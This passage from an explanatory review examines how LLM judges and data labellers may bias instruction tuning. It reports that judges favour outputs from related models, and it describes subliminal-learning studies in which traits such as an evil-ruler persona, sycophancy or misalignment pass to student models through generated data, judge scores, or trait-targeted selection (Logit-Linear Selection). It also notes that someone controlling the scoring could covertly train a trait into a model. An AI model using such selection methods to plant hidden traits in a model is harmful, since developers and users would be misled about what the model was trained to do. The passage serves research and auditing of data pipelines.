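Much of the effect seems to come from style and format. In 82.4% of cases, a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer, although the judges could not reliably recognise their own students. After another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

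In a pool with one writer, such as Alpaca, the selected and random examples share that writer's style, so any leakage from the style into a judge's scores should affect both tuned models about equally. A mixed pool is riskier because a GPT labeller might choose more responses by GPT models, and a GPT judge might then favour the tuned model for sounding like them. Pang and colleagues' study has this weakness in its comparison of the DS2 models with the LIMA model, which DS2 matched or beat. GPT-4o-mini both supplied one set of ratings and judged the comparison, and much of the DS2 pool came from OpenAI's models.

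Circularity cannot explain every result that favours a labeller. The main judge in the CaR study was PandaLM, whose developers trained it with help from GPT-3.5, the model that graded the AlpaGasus data. If PandaLM had inherited GPT-3.5's biases, it should have favoured AlpaGasus, but it rated CaR higher on all four test sets. AlpaGasus also beat the model trained on the full dataset when humans judged the outputs.

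Telling a judge to be fair is unlikely to stop it favouring related models. Li and colleagues used human judgements to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias. Correcting the scores afterwards, with a bias estimate from a separate set of examples, lowered the difference to 7.3. A developer can also use a judge from another family, include tests with checkable answers, and have people judge a sample of the comparisons.

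### Traits that pass through generated data

A labeller might also pass on traits unrelated to quality. This possibility comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that does not appear to contain it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The same process could transmit misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour.

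The *Nature* version of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a student model learned a teacher model's trait even from data without any references to it. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model. According to a Nature Asia summary, the researchers acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simple and that the mechanism is unclear.

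In these experiments, the teacher wrote every number, so it had many chances to leave statistical traces of its preference. A labeller only chooses examples from a pool and cannot change their wording, so the original result does not show that a labeller with a trait would pass it on.

Filtering may still shape the tuned model when a teacher writes the data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a filter that removed 39% to 84% of a biased teacher's output in three settings, and almost nothing from the control models. In the setting with the heaviest losses, only 22 of 60 prompts still had any examples. The student could then pick up the trait from which prompts remained, which checking the examples one by one would not reveal. The evidence for this is weak. Students tended to show more of the trait when less data survived, but the pattern could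 be due to chance (p = 0.109) and partly reflects how strongly each teacher expressed the trait. Larger models also passed on their traits when the filter kept most of the data.

### Traits that pass through scores

In a stricter test, the student writes the data and the model with the trait only scores it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) ran this test with two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, where one wrote number sequences and the other, biased towards an animal, judged them.

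In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores to train a small student model by reinforcement learning. The student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers for each prompt. The judge, which had been given a strong preference for a particular animal, scored each list, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely. The researchers paired each run with another whose judge favoured a different animal, so that changes common to both runs would cancel out.

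The student moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two of the 48 had failed an initial check, and the researchers did not detect a reliable effect in the rest. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, which is strong evidence that the transfer happened through the scores.

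Judges told that they loved an animal favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones. Telling a judge that it hated the animal instead left most of the preferences about number size unchanged, so the mere presence of the animal's name in the prompt seems to have caused much of the bias. If this also holds for quality grading, irrelevant details in a grading prompt could slightly change which examples get high scores.

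The effects were small. The researchers illustrate a typical shift as a change of about 7% in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names, and in several successful combinations the student's actual choices hardly changed. They did not detect any transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But when they repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these traits appeared in the student's answers.

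### Traits that pass through selection from existing data

The strongest evidence about selection alone comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection (LLS), starts with a model and a system prompt s that describes a trait, such as "You really love owls". For a request p and an existing response r, it computes how much the system prompt raises the probability of the response:

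score(p, r) = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

The experiments use preference data, in which each request has a preferred and a rejected response. A pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. For example, if the system prompt raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −42 to −40 and that of the rejected response from −51 to −50, the responses score 2 and 1, so the pair scores 1. LLS keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them.

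Most pairs have nothing to do with owls, and each pushes the student only slightly towards or away from the trait. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and each pushes by 0.01. If the directions are random, the pushes mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If the selection includes only pairs that push towards the trait, the total is 100. The real effects need not add up exactly, but Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that language models are close enough to linear for this reasoning to work.

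In one experiment, the system prompt told the scoring model to answer in Spanish. The preference dataset contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. Other selected subsets made students prefer an animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The same subsets also had these effects on students from other model families, unlike the number sequences in the original research.

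Later studies have used the same method. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected preference pairs with prompts describing an extremely sycophantic or an evil model. Training on these pairs increased the targeted trait compared with both the original model and a model trained on random pairs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applied the method to pairs from four public datasets, including Stack Exchange and OpenAssistant. MIT lecture notes suggest that such training amplifies tendencies the model already has, rather than adding new information. This would help explain how a model can start answering in Spanish without seeing any Spanish examples.

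| Study | What the model with the trait did | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Wrote number sequences | Acquired the trait when it shared the teacher's base model |
| Kim and Choi | Scored the student's own lists | Small shift in 17 of 48 combinations, none detected across families |
| Aden-Ali and colleagues | Scored existing preference pairs for selection | Acquired the trait, including across families |

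So choosing examples can be enough to give a model a trait that no single example shows. These studies do not test whether an ordinary quality labeller does this by accident. LLS selects directly for the trait, whereas a labeller asked about accuracy would favour the trait only as far as its grades happen to correlate with the LLS score.

That correlation is probably low. If it were 0.05 and both scores followed bell curves, selecting by grade would raise the average LLS score only a twentieth as much as selecting the same number of examples by LLS. Whatever else the model learns from the selected examples could also weaken the trait.

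The successful experiments used preference pairs and DPO, but Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to be less effective on instruction-tuning data. Such datasets are often less diverse, and their examples also push the model towards other behaviour.

Deliberate misuse is a more realistic concern. Someone who controls the scoring could select ordinary-looking examples that train a trait into the model, and a reviewer reading them one at a time might find nothing wrong. An audit would need to check the selection rule or test the tuned model, as well as read the examples.

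A developer could test for accidental transfer by borrowing Kim and Choi's paired design. The same labeller would grade one pool twice, with a different irrelevant trait in its system prompt each time. The developer would then tune a model on each selection and ask both models about both traits. Tuning models on several random selections of the same size would show how much the answers vary by chance.
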